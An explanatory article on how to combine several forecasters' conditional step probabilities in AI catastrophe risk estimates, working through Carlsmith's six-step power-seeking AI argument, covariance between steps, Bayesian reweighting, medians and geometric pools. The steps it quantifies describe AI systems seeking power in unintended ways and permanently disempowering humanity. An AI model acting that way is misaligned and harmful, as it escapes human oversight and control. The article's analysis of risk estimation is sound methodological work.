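# Pooling several forecasters' step probabilities in estimates of AI catastrophe risk

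## Step probabilities and two ways to combine them

An estimate of AI catastrophe risk is a probability that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will do irreversible harm to humanity as a whole, for instance by killing most people or permanently taking control of the world from them. No such catastrophe has happened, so forecasters have no past rate to use and must rely largely on judgment. To make this easier, many split the catastrophe into steps. They estimate the probability of each step given that all the earlier steps have happened, then multiply these probabilities. This kind of estimate is called a decomposition, and each conditional probability a forecaster gives is called a step probability.

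The approach comes from older fields. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) draws on event tree analysis, in which an engineer starts from a single event, such as a component failure, and maps the chains of consequences that could follow.

Suppose ten experts each give six step probabilities and a policymaker wants a single figure. One can either average each step across the experts and then multiply the six averages, or multiply each expert's six probabilities and then average the ten products. The two results can differ several-fold.

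### Why a chain of conditional probabilities multiplies

A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. Mathematicians write P(B | A) for "the probability of B given A" and define it as

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the rule behind every decomposition:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

A third event C adds the factor P(C | A and B), and each further event adds a factor conditional on all the earlier events.

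The step probabilities can be multiplied even if the steps affect one another, because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Independence is needed only when multiplying unconditional probabilities. For example, say A and B are each 50% likely overall, and B happens 90% of the time if A does and 10% of the time if A does not. The probability that both happen is 50% times the conditional 90%, or 45%. Multiplying the two overall probabilities would give 25%, which is wrong because it ignores the dependence.

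The rule requires the forecaster to estimate the probability of the second step given the first. Someone who writes down 50% for the second step because B seems that likely in general will get a product that is too low. The rule also applies to one coherent set of probabilities, such as a careful person might hold. It isn't guaranteed to hold when each step's probability is an average over different people.

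### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, describes one route to an existential catastrophe by 2070, in which people build AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended and then lose control of them. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures still open to human civilisation. The paper divides this route into steps, and it is a useful test case because several groups of reviewers and forecasters have estimated probabilities for the same steps.

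The systems in question outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research or political strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably well how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith called them "APS" systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. The table lists the six steps with Carlsmith's probabilities from April 2021, each conditional on all the steps above it.

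| Step | What has to be true by 2070 | Step probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Building APS systems is possible and financially feasible | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
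| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems do seek power this way, causing more than $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The last column means that, out of 1,000 possible futures, 650 pass the first step, and 520 of those also pass the second. The third step leaves 208, the fourth 135, the fifth 54, and the sixth about 51.

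The timelines number was Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, informed by other research at Open Philanthropy and by expert opinion. For incentives, Carlsmith expected planning and strategic awareness to help with many tasks that people want AI to do, and left 20% mainly for the chance that collections of narrow, specialised systems would do those tasks instead. Alignment difficulty was harder to judge. Building a system that behaves well in every possible situation looked very difficult, but building one that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet might not be so difficult.

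The effect of conditioning is clear at the fourth step. Carlsmith argued that if alignment is hard and the incentives are strong, developers are probably building systems that would seek power if deployed and that somebody will be tempted to deploy anyway, so the probability of a serious failure "goes up a lot". At the fifth step the probability falls back to 40%. A trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far from the end of human control, though Carlsmith thought the situation would look dire by that point.

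Carlsmith asked readers to treat all of these estimates as tentative. The product was about 1% with low-end inputs and about 40% with high-end inputs, and Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood and on which considerations were salient at the time. The product is also a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen without one of the steps. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two to account for this.

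Long chains of steps also introduce biases. People may find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened, and so treat the steps as less related than they are. They may also avoid very high probabilities, which lowers the total further with each added step. Six steps at 90% each give a total of 53%. As a partial check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. Carlsmith considered this weak evidence, being already used to the six-step version.

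These figures are out of date, since Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to above 10% in May 2022. In a November 2025 post about leaving Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. That question is looser and has no 2070 deadline. The 2021 numbers remain useful because they are complete and other people answered the same six questions.

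### Pooling: the order and the average

One of those people wrote *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, which summarizes Carlsmith's report and gives the writer's own step probabilities of 75%, 90%, 55%, 85%, 50% and 90%. These multiply to about 14%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%. Getting a single figure from the two forecasters requires pooling, which means combining several people's probabilities into one.

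Step-first pooling combines people's answers to each step and then multiplies the pooled steps. The averages here are 70%, 85%, 47.5%, 75%, 45% and 92.5%, and their product is 8.8%. Person-first pooling multiplies the steps within each person and then combines the totals. The two totals here are 5.1% and 14.2%, and their average is 9.7%. The results differ by less than a percentage point, so the choice of method hardly matters for two people who disagree this mildly.

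One can also ignore the steps and pool stated totals, which are the overall probabilities people give when asked for them directly. A forecaster's stated total may differ from the product of their step probabilities. The forecaster may be allowing for paths outside the decomposition, as Carlsmith did with the extra point or two, or may not have reconciled the two answers.

The discrepancy can be large. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, reported the answers of a panel of superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events. Multiplying the panel's median for each step gives about 0.2%, while its median answer for all six steps together was 1%, about five times as high. A reader could fairly take either number as the panel's view.

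Whichever order an analyst picks, there is still the choice of average. Three are common.

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of forecasters. A weighted version, in which some forecasters count for more than others, is called a linear pool.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size, or the midpoint of the middle two if there is an even number of answers.

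A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 80% becomes 4 (four to one). The geometric mean of odds is the nth root of the product of all n forecasters' odds. Dividing that mean by one plus itself turns it back into a probability.

In an example from *Aggregating forecasts*, Alice gives an 80% chance of rain and Bob gives 99%, so their odds are 4 and 99. The geometric mean of the odds is the square root of their product, about 19.9, which converts back to a probability of 19.9/20.9, or 95.2%. The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is 89.5%. The method uses odds because the geometric means of the raw probabilities, 89.0% for rain and 4.5% for no rain, do not add up to 100%.

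For moderate probabilities, the choice of average may make little difference. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, pool 30% and 80% and get 55% with the arithmetic mean and 57% with the geometric mean of odds. They also show that the arithmetic mean is correct when one of several alternative cases applies and nobody knows which, while the geometric mean of odds is correct when, for example, both forecasters are reporting the same evidence.

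Forecasts of AI catastrophe are often extreme, and the averages then differ widely. If three people give 1%, 5% and 60%, the arithmetic mean is 22%, the median is 5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives about 8.5%.

### Two forecasters, two steps

The effect of the order is clearest in the smallest case. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and all averages are arithmetic means. One forecaster gives a 90% probability to the first step and 90% to the second, given the first. Another gives 10% for both.

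Step-first, each step averages to 50%, and the total is

(0.9 + 0.1)/2 × (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

Person-first, the worried forecaster's total is 81% and the unworried one's is 1%, so the pooled total is

(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1)/2 = (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 41%.

Both calculations use the same four numbers, and both are arithmetically correct. They give different results because the forecaster with the high probability on the first step also has the high probability on the second, and averaging each step separately loses this pattern. Asking the forecasters directly for their total probabilities and averaging those could give a third result. If the first said 70% and the second said 5%, the average would be 37.5%.

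The difference matters because people want to use such estimates to make decisions. Murray and colleagues argue in their methodology paper that regulators and developers can compare step-by-step risk estimates with a risk threshold to help decide whether to deploy an AI system. They take aviation as their model, where the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. If the threshold were anywhere between 25% and 41%, the estimate for the two forecasters above would pass or fail depending on how the analyst combined their probabilities, which the analyst may not have mentioned.

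Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) describe their procedure in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They asked nine cybersecurity experts about the parts of one attack scenario, including the number of attackers, the chance of success and the damage. They drew random values across all of these factors together for each expert, then mixed the results across experts. This is person-first pooling of yearly economic damage instead of a single probability.

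Without a description like that, comparing two published figures is risky. If the analyst switched from person-first to step-first pooling, a panel's estimate could fall from 41% last year to 25% this year even though every expert gave the same answers. Readers could mistake the drop for a sign that the experts had become much less worried.

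## Why the order changes the answer

The two results differ, 25% versus 41%, because the same person gives the high answer on both steps. Covariance is a standard measure of this pattern. It is positive if forecasters who give above-average answers on one step tend to give above-average answers on another, and negative if they tend to give below-average answers there. When every average is an arithmetic mean, the covariance equals the gap between the two results.

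### The two-step identity

Let a be one forecaster's probability for the first step and b the same person's probability for the second step, given the first. Let ā and b̄ be the averages of these answers over the whole panel. Each forecaster sits some distance from each average, so

a = ā + d and b = b̄ + e,

where d and e are that person's deviations. The forecaster's own total is the product

ab = āb̄ + āe + b̄d + de.

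Now average this over the panel. The first term is the same for everyone. The second and third terms disappear, because deviations from an average always add up to zero. What remains is

average of ab = ā × b̄ + average of de.

The left side is the person-first result, and ā × b̄ is the step-first result. The average of de is the covariance. (Spreadsheets offer two versions of the covariance. The identity needs the one that divides by the number of forecasters, not by one fewer.)

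When one forecaster gives both steps 90% and the other gives both 10%, each step averages 50%. The worried forecaster is 40 points above average on both steps and the unworried one is 40 points below, so de is 0.4 × 0.4 for the first and (−0.4) × (−0.4) for the second, which are both 0.16. The covariance is the average of the two, also 0.16. Adding those 16 points to 25%, the product of the averages, gives 41%.

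Now suppose one forecaster answers 90% and then 10%, and the other answers 10% and then 90%. The step averages are still 50% and 50%, so step-first pooling still gives 25%. But each forecaster is now above average on one step and below average on the other, so the covariance is −0.16 and person-first pooling gives 9%. Each forecaster's own total is also 9%, so step-first pooling gives nearly three times the risk they both estimate.

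Forecasters can have good reasons for answers like these. In Carlsmith's fourth and fifth steps, AI systems first cause a trillion dollars of damage and then disempower humanity. One forecaster might think that clumsy, fairly weak systems could easily do the damage, but that people would then shut them down. Another might think that only an extremely capable system could do that much damage, which makes the fourth step unlikely, but that such a system would probably not stop there. The first forecaster would then give a higher probability than the other on the fourth step and a lower one on the fifth.

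Step-first pooling gives the same figure for both panels because it uses only the average of each column of answers. An analyst could randomly shuffle the second column among the forecasters without changing that figure.

The covariance equals the correlation between the two sets of answers multiplied by the standard deviation of each set. So there is no gap if everyone agrees about one step, however much they disagree about the other. The gap is large only if forecasters disagree substantially about both steps and their answers to the two are correlated.

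When the probabilities are low, even a tiny covariance can change the estimate a lot. Suppose nine forecasters give 1% for each of two steps and a tenth gives 10% for each. Both steps average 1.9%, so the step-first result is 0.036%. The person-first result is 0.109%. The covariance is only 0.07 percentage points, but it triples the estimate.

### More than two steps

For a longer chain, one can add a step at a time. Suppose an analyst has already pooled the first few steps person-first. Each forecaster has a running product, which is the probability that person gives to getting this far. The running product takes the place of a, the next step's answer takes the place of b, and the same identity applies:

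new pooled total = old pooled total × average answer at the new step + covariance,

where the covariance is between the forecasters' running products and their answers at the new step. For three steps with answers a, b and c, this works out to

average of abc = āb̄c̄ + c̄ × cov(a, b) + cov(ab, c).

The covariance from the second step is multiplied by the average answer at the third step and, in a longer chain, by all the later averages. An early covariance therefore shrinks in percentage points as the chain goes on. The step-first total shrinks at the same rate, so the early covariance stays the same size relative to that total.

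The answers from Carlsmith and the writer who gave about 14% are a real example of this. The last column of the table is the covariance that enters at each step, in percentage points.

| Step | Carlsmith | Second forecaster | Step-first so far | Person-first so far | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 75% | 70.0% | 70.0% | none |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 59.5% | 59.8% | +0.25 |
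| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 55% | 28.3% | 29.0% | +0.58 |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 85% | 21.2% | 22.5% | +0.82 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | 9.5% | 10.6% | +0.45 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 8.8% | 9.7% | −0.13 |

The second forecaster gives higher probabilities than Carlsmith on the first five steps, so the covariance is positive until the last step. On that step, Carlsmith's probability is higher, and the gap narrows a little.

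Calculating the total both ways is a safer check for a gap than looking at the correlations between pairs of steps. Pairwise correlations can miss part of the gap because the identity uses the running product, not the earlier steps one at a time. Suppose four forecasters answer three questions. One gives 90% to all three steps. The other three each give 90% to a different step and 10% to the remaining two. Every step averages 50%, and the covariance between any two steps is exactly zero, so an analyst who saw only the pairwise correlations would expect no gap. However, step-first pooling gives 12.5%, while the forecasters' own totals are 72.9%, 0.9%, 0.9% and 0.9%, which average 18.9%.

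### Dependence between events and covariance across people

Dependence between the events themselves, such as whether a serious AI failure makes disempowerment more likely, is separate from the pattern of answers across forecasters. Either can exist without the other, but people discussing these estimates often confuse them.

Suppose two forecasters both hold the views in the earlier example of dependent events, so each answers 50% for the first step and 90% for the second. Both ways of pooling give 45%, because the forecasters agree.

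The gap between 25% and 41% remains even if the forecasters at 90/90 and 10/10 each believe that the two steps are independent. The worried one would then give the second step 90% whether or not the first happened, and the unworried one would give it 10% either way.

Conditional wording lets each forecaster multiply the probabilities of dependent steps, but it doesn't make it safe to pool each step across forecasters before multiplying. This is because the wording accounts for how each forecaster thinks the events are related, not for the same people giving the high answers throughout. Better questions and more careful forecasters would improve every individual total and might still leave the covariance between steps just as large.

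The two are connected, however, and this explains much of the confusion. Suppose a reader gives equal trust to the two forecasters who see no dependence. The reader's probability is then 50% for the first step, 50% for the second step taken alone, and 41% for both. The probability of the second step given the first is therefore 0.41/0.50, or 82%. So the reader should treat the steps as strongly related even though neither forecaster does.

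This is reasonable because the reader doesn't know which forecaster to believe. If the first step happens, the reader should trust the worried forecaster more, because that forecaster expected it and the unworried one thought it unlikely. The worried forecaster also thinks the second step is likely.

### The weights that make the two orders agree

As the 82% suggests, to average each step separately and still get the person-first total, the analyst has to change how much weight each forecaster gets from one step to the next.

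At every step, take the probability that each forecaster gave to reaching that step, which is the product of the person's answers to all the earlier ones. At the first step this is 100% for everyone. Then set

weight at step k = the forecaster's probability of reaching step k / the sum of everyone's probabilities of reaching step k.

To see why this works, write out the weighted average at step k. On top is the sum, over all forecasters, of the probability of reaching step k times the answer at step k. But that product is just the forecaster's probability of reaching step k + 1. So

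weighted average at step k = total probability of reaching step k + 1 / total probability of reaching step k,

where "total" means added up over the panel. When the analyst multiplies these fractions together, the top of each cancels the bottom of the next. What survives is the sum of everyone's final products, divided by the starting total, which is the number of forecasters. That is the person-first average.

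The forecasters at 90/90 and 10/10 have equal weights at the first step, so the average is 50%. At the second step, the worried forecaster gets 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 90% of the weight, and the unworried one gets 10%. The weighted average is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%, so the pooled probability of both steps is 50% × 82% = 41%.

Suppose one forecaster gives the two steps 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 10% and 90%. The forecaster who expected the first step still gets 90% of the weight at the second, but thinks the second step is unlikely. The weighted average is therefore only 18%, and the estimate for both steps together is 9%. The formula lowers the estimate here, although it raised it in the other case.

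These weights come from Bayes' rule, under which a hypothesis gains credibility in proportion to the probability it gave to what then happened. Here, each forecaster's full set of answers is a hypothesis, and all of them start with equal weight. If the first step happens, a forecaster who gave it 90% gets nine times as much weight as one who gave it 10%. The analyst can work out these weights in advance, because the second step's probability is conditional on the first step happening.

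If the first step does not happen, the unworried forecaster gains weight, but the chain has stopped, so the new weights never enter the calculation. Only forecasters who gave the earlier steps relatively high probabilities can gain influence over the later ones. Someone who gave an early step 0% has no influence on the steps after it, which seems fair, since that person's later answers were about a world they considered impossible.

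If the analyst trusts some forecasters more than others from the start, the formula should multiply each forecaster's probability of reaching the step by that forecaster's starting weight.

No fixed set of weights works for every panel. Suppose the analyst gives the forecaster who is at 90% on the first step the same weight, v, at both steps. To get 41% from the panel at 90/90 and 10/10, v has to be about 68%. To get 9% from the panel at 90/10 and 10/90, v has to be 0% or 100%, which means ignoring one of the two forecasters. The first-step answers are the same in both panels, so the analyst can't choose v without looking at how the second-step answers pair with them. A v of 68% would also raise the first step's average from 50% to 64%.

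This may seem to conflict with the usual definition of a linear pool, in which the weights never change. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, by Dietrich and List, includes a proof that, for a large class of sets of events, only a linear pool with the same weights for every event meets two requirements. The group's probability for an event must depend only on the members' probabilities for that event, and pooling must preserve certain unanimous judgments.

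The "events" here are outcomes such as "the first step happens" and "both steps happen". The probability of the second step given the first is the probability of both steps divided by the probability of the first. Equal weights on the events give 41% for both steps and 50% for the first, so the probability of the second step given the first is 82%. Keeping the weights on events constant therefore forces the weights on conditional probabilities to shift. If an analyst instead keeps the weights on the step probabilities constant, the estimate for the catastrophe as a whole is no longer a linear pool, even though each step's average looks like one.

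The shifting weights are also useful for reporting a pooled number for each step, which readers often want and a person-first total alone doesn't provide. The reweighted step averages multiply to that total, while the simple averages don't and would be confusing if published next to it. The disadvantage of reweighting is that the figure for a late step describes the views of the members who thought that step was reachable, rather than those of the typical panel member.

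### Aida and Bjorn

An extreme example from an online argument over a survey of AI risk uses two invented forecasters. Aida gives 10% for each of six steps, and Bjorn gives 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million for Aida and about 94% for Bjorn, so the person-first average is 47%. The step-first method averages the two answers for each step, which gives 54.5%, and multiplies the six averages to get 2.6%. The person-first figure is about 18 times the step-first figure, though both use the same twelve answers.

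| Step | Bjorn's weight | Reweighted average | Person-first so far | Step-first so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 54.5% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| 2 | 90.8% | 90.8% | 49.5% | 29.7% |
| 3 | 99.0% | 98.1% | 48.6% | 16.2% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 98.9% | 48.0% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 99.99% | 99.0% | 47.6% | 4.8% |
| 6 | 99.999% | 99.0% | 47.1% | 2.6% |

Almost all the doubt in the person-first figure comes at the first step. If the world gets past that step, Bjorn's forecast has done far better than Aida's, and by the third step Aida's opinion hardly counts. Step-first pooling gives Aida half the weight at all six steps, including the last, which Aida thought the world had a one in 100,000 chance of reaching.

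The person-first figure is the average risk if a single coin toss decides whose numbers are right at every step, while the step-first figure is the average if each step gets its own toss. Six tosses can come out in 64 equally likely ways, and Bjorn wins all six in only one of them. That one outcome accounts for more than half of the 2.6%. In 50 of the 64, each forecaster wins between two and four times, and the risk is 1% or less.

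The commenter who proposed the example said that averaging the totals assumes we live either in Aida's world or in Bjorn's, while averaging the steps assumes that each of them is probably right about some of the steps. The commenter found the second assumption hard to believe, because two people who disagree this much, and in the same direction every time, probably have different models of the world. If chance alone decided who gave the lower number at each step, the same person would be lower on all six only once in 32 times. The commenter also believed that among alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, some are more optimistic than others across many questions.

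That inference is plausible, but the covariance alone doesn't establish it. A person might give low answers to every question because of a theory about AI, out of habit, or because they didn't notice that each question assumes the earlier steps have happened. The covariance would be the same in each case.

The commenter added that learning Bjorn was wrong about the first step should make people trust him less about the other five. The Bayesian weights are based on the same idea. But if "wrong" means that the first step didn't happen, the later steps no longer matter for this route to catastrophe. The calculation uses the opposite case, where the first step happens and Aida loses credit. Before they know whether the first step happens, people could also learn that Bjorn's 99% was badly argued. Then they should trust him less from the start, and the person-first figure would fall in proportion,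 to 9.4% if his starting weight were 10%.

The survey's author disagreed and preferred a figure of 0.4%, on the grounds that Aida's one in a million affects the 47% almost exactly as an estimate of 1% would. That is true, since the average would rise only from 47.1% to 47.6% if Aida's total were 1%. But it is the right result for someone who thinks Aida and Bjorn are equally likely to be right, because that person puts half the probability on a world where the risk is 94%, however confident Aida is. The author also thought that any single number would mislead here and that people should look at the whole spread of possible risks. After seeing that the correlations in the actual survey were smaller than expected, the commenter conceded that the argument was less a case for the arithmetic mean than a case against assuming complete independence.

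Their exchange conflated two separate choices. The commenter had presented 0.4% as the result of either using a geometric mean or splitting the problem into stages, but these operations give different results. The 0.4% comes from taking the geometric mean of the odds for each person's total probability. Bjorn's odds are about 16 to 1 in favour and Aida's are about a million to 1 against, so the geometric mean is about 0.004, or 0.4% as a probability. Taking the geometric mean of the odds at each step instead gives odds of √(1/9 × 99), or about 3.3, which is a probability of 76.8%. Multiplying that probability across the six steps gives 20.6%.

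| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Person-first | 47.1% | 0.4% |
| Step-first | 2.6% | 20.6% |

For the same set of answers, pooling each step first gives a much lower figure than the other order when using the arithmetic mean, but a figure about 50 times higher when using the geometric mean of odds. The covariance identity relies on the arithmetic mean of a sum being the sum of the means, and the geometric mean of odds does not have that property.

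## What medians and geometric means do to the problem

The covariance formula holds only for arithmetic means, but other averages have problems of their own. A median limits the effect of a single extreme answer, but it can make the gap larger. Geometric means fit naturally with multiplication, but only one kind closes the gap, and it gives probabilities that don't add up to 100%.

### Medians and majority votes

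With two forecasters, the median is the midpoint of their answers, which is also the arithmetic mean. The pair at 90/90 and 10/10 therefore still gives 25% step-first and 41% person-first. With three or more forecasters, the median can differ from the mean.

| | First step | Second step, given the first | Own total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Forecaster 2 | 10% | 90% | 9% |
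| Forecaster 3 | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Median | 90% | 90% | 9% |

Multiplying the step medians gives 81%, nine times the median of the forecasters' totals. With arithmetic means of the same answers, the step-first result is 40% and the person-first result is 33%, so in this case using medians makes the gap between the two methods much larger.

Legal scholars noticed the same pattern in courts. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe three judges deciding whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if a valid contract existed and the defendant breached it. One judge accepts the contract but not the breach, another accepts the breach but not the contract, and the third accepts both. If the judges vote directly on liability, the defendant wins two to one. If they vote on each premise and apply the law to the results, both premises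 pass two to one and the defendant loses. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

Replacing each "yes" on a premise with 90% and each "no" with 10% turns the court into the panel in the table. This works because the median acts like a majority vote. With an odd number of members, it is above 50% exactly when most members' probabilities are.

In a more extreme case of theirs, three workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different premise, so a majority accepts each premise, but all three oppose the purchase. In a forecasting version, each person would give 90% to two steps and 10% to the third. All three would put the total risk at 8.1%, but multiplying the median for each step would give 72.9%.

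List and Pettit deal only with yes-or-no judgments and expressly set aside degrees of confidence. They prove that no procedure meeting some undemanding conditions can always turn consistent individual judgments into consistent collective ones. A group can follow the majority on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can overrule the majority on a premise or the conclusion. An analyst using medians faces much the same choice. The analyst can publish 90%, 90% and 9%, which are the correct medians for each column but which no one could coherently believe together, or publish 81% as the total, which overrules two of the three forecasters.

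Probabilities leave more room for compromise than votes. In the second part of *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, Dietrich and List (2014) study groups that pool their probabilities for basic events first and let these constrain everything else. Under similar conditions to those in which this approach lets one member decide every premise for yes-or-no judgments, it leads to a weighted arithmetic mean on the premises for probabilities, which is much more acceptable. But the basic events in their examples are events like "rain" and "heat", not "heat, given rain", so the group still needs to estimate how the two are correlated to get the probability of both.

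If an odd number of forecasters rank in the same order on every step, the product of the step medians equals the median of their totals, because the same person is in the middle throughout. Arithmetic means can still differ in this case. For a panel that answers 10/10, 50/50 and 90/90 on two steps, the medians give 25% by either method, but the step means multiply to 25% while the mean total is 36%. When forecasters change places between steps, the product of the step medians can be higher or lower than the median total. With answers of 20/95, 95/20 and 30/30, the step medians are both 30% and multiply to 9%, while the median total is 19%.

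Taking medians of complete outcomes doesn't help either. A two-step chain can fail at the first step, fail at the second, or end in catastrophe if both steps happen. For the panel in the table, the median probabilities of these outcomes are 10%, 9% and 9%. They add up to 28%, though one of the three outcomes must occur. Rescaling them to total 100% would put the catastrophe at 32%, which matches neither of the earlier answers.

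### Geometric means, with and without rescaling

The geometric mean of raw probabilities gives the same total whether the steps are pooled and then multiplied or multiplied and then pooled, because the root of a product is the product of the roots. For the forecasters at 90/90 and 10/10, each step pools to √(0.9 × 0.1) = 30%, and the two steps multiply to 9%. Their totals are 81% and 1%, which pool to √(0.81 × 0.01), also 9%.

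However, the forecasters give 10% and 90% to the first step *not* happening, and the geometric mean of those is also 30%. The pooled forecast therefore gives 30% to the step happening and 30% to it not happening, which leaves 40% unassigned. Similarly, it gives 9% to catastrophe and √(0.19 × 0.99), or 43%, to no catastrophe. Comparing that 9% with a risk threshold as if it were an ordinary probability would be a mistake.

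The usual fix is to divide each pooled probability by the sum of the pooled probabilities for all possible outcomes, so that they add up to 1. For a single yes-or-no question, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds. However, the result then depends again on whether pooling comes before or after multiplying the step probabilities.

If we pool by step, the odds for each step are 9 and 1/9. Their geometric mean is 1, which is a probability of 50%, so the total probability is 50% × 50% = 25%.

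The totals of 81% and 1% correspond to odds of 0.81/0.19, or about 4.26, and 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101. The geometric mean of these odds is about 0.2075, which gives a pooled probability of 0.2075/1.2075, or 17.2%.

An analyst can also pool each complete outcome and then rescale:

| Outcome | Worried forecaster | Unworried forecaster | Geometric mean | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at step one | 10% | 90% | 30% | 62.5% |
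| Fails at step two | 9% | 9% | 9% | 18.75% |
| Both steps happen | 81% | 1% | 9% | 18.75% |
| Sum | 100% | 100% | 48% | 100% |

Statisticians call this last method, a weighted geometric mean of each complete outcome followed by rescaling, a logarithmic pool.

All three calculations divide the same 9% for catastrophe by different sums. Pooling by step divides it by (0.3 + 0.3) × (0.3 + 0.3), or 36%. Pooling the three outcomes divides it by 48%, and pooling the totals divides it by about 52.4%. The sum grows as the analyst merges outcomes, because the geometric mean of the merged probabilities is at least as large as the sum of the separate geometric means. Here, the two ways of avoiding catastrophe have geometric means of 30% and 9%, which add up to 39%, but merging them first gives a geometric mean of 43%.

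With the geometric mean of odds, the step-first figure can therefore never be lower than the person-first one. Multiplying out the sums for the steps gives one term for every combination of "yes" and "no" answers, which divides the outcomes as finely as possible, while pooling the totals divides them as coarsely as possible. This is why Aida and Bjorn's pooled estimate is 20.6% step-first and only 0.4% person-first. The covariance between their answers determines the direction of the gap for arithmetic means, but not for the geometric mean of odds.

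The same sensitivity appears in ordinary forecasts. In an example from *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025), two people both give no rain a 50% chance, but one gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, while the other reverses these. Pooling over just "rain" and "no rain" leaves the chance of no rain at 50%. Pooling with heavy and light rain as separate outcomes raises it to about 51.5%.

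Geometric pooling can give incompatible results when outcomes are combined or split, but not when they are merely relabelled. In the discussion of *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, a commenter shows that the results stay compatible if two experts switch from one continuous quantity to another that corresponds to it one-to-one. Someone who only wants to know whether a catastrophe happens has two outcomes to pool. Asking where the chain fails as well raises that to at least three, and neither list is obviously the right one.

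### The theorems behind the conflict

In the 1980s, statisticians studied whether some less familiar average would work. They wrote down requirements for a pooling rule and proved which rules could meet them. In their setting, each person has a joint distribution, which gives a probability for every combination of the events, and the rule combines these into one joint distribution for the group.

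Marginalization requires that pooling everyone's full distributions and then reading off an event's probability give the same result as pooling only their probabilities for that event. Unanimity requires that if everyone has the same full distribution, the group has it too. If there are more than two possible outcomes and the rule has to work for any set of opinions, only a linear pool meets both requirements. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, credit the classic version of this theorem to Aczél and Wagner in 1980 and McConway in 1981.

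The condition on the number of outcomes matters because a single yes-or-no question has only two, and there the geometric mean of odds meets both requirements. A chain of two steps already has three, so it falls under the theorem. The theorem also explains why the medians added up to 28% rather than 100%. A median depends only on the answers for the event in question, and it preserves unanimity, so if medians always added up to 100% they would have to be a linear pool, which they are not.

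This result depends partly on assuming unanimity. Genest (1984), in *Pooling operators with the marginalization property*, dropped that assumption and found a somewhat larger family of pooling rules, in which the group's distribution can also include a fixed distribution unrelated to the members' opinions, and some members can have negative weights. These extra options wouldn't be much use for summarising a panel.

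Another requirement is that a pooling rule be externally Bayesian: when everyone receives the same new information, the result should be the same whether the members update before pooling or the group pools first and then updates. In a risk chain, the information might be that the first step has happened. For the forecasters at 90/90 and 10/10, the logarithmic pool then gives the second step 50% in either order. The linear pool gives 50% if the forecasters update first and 82% if the group pools first.

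Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that the logarithmic pool is the only externally Bayesian rule under certain regularity conditions, which matter but are often left out. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, describe the whole class of such rules and the further conditions that lead to geometric averages. Dietrich and List explain in their survey that other externally Bayesian rules also preserve unanimity, with weights that depend systematically on the opinions themselves. They consider the extra assumptions needed to exclude these rules technical and not very compelling. Every forecaster must also give every outcome a probability above zero, because a single zero makes the group's geometric mean for that outcome zero.

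No rule can have all of these properties unless one person's opinion always becomes the group's. Genest proved this in another 1984 paper, *A conflict between two axioms for combining subjective distributions*. By the theorem about linear pools, marginalization and unanimity force the rule to be linear. Elkin and Pettigrew then cite a 1964 result by Madansky for two people. If a linear pool gives the same answer before and after updating, then one person has all the weight, or the two agree about how likely the information was, or they agree about what would follow from it. In a chain, this means they agree about the first step or about the second, and in either case their step probabilities have no covariance. A general rule can't assume either kind of agreement.

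We therefore have to give up at least one property, and there are reasonable arguments for giving up external Bayesianity. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine two equally expert racegoers, Daniel and Fang. Daniel thought it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday, and Fang thought it very unlikely. Elkin and Pettigrew think that once the two read that Sugar won, the group should trust Daniel more about today's race. A linear pool does this automatically when the group updates, using the same shifting weights that reconcile the two orders for a risk chain.

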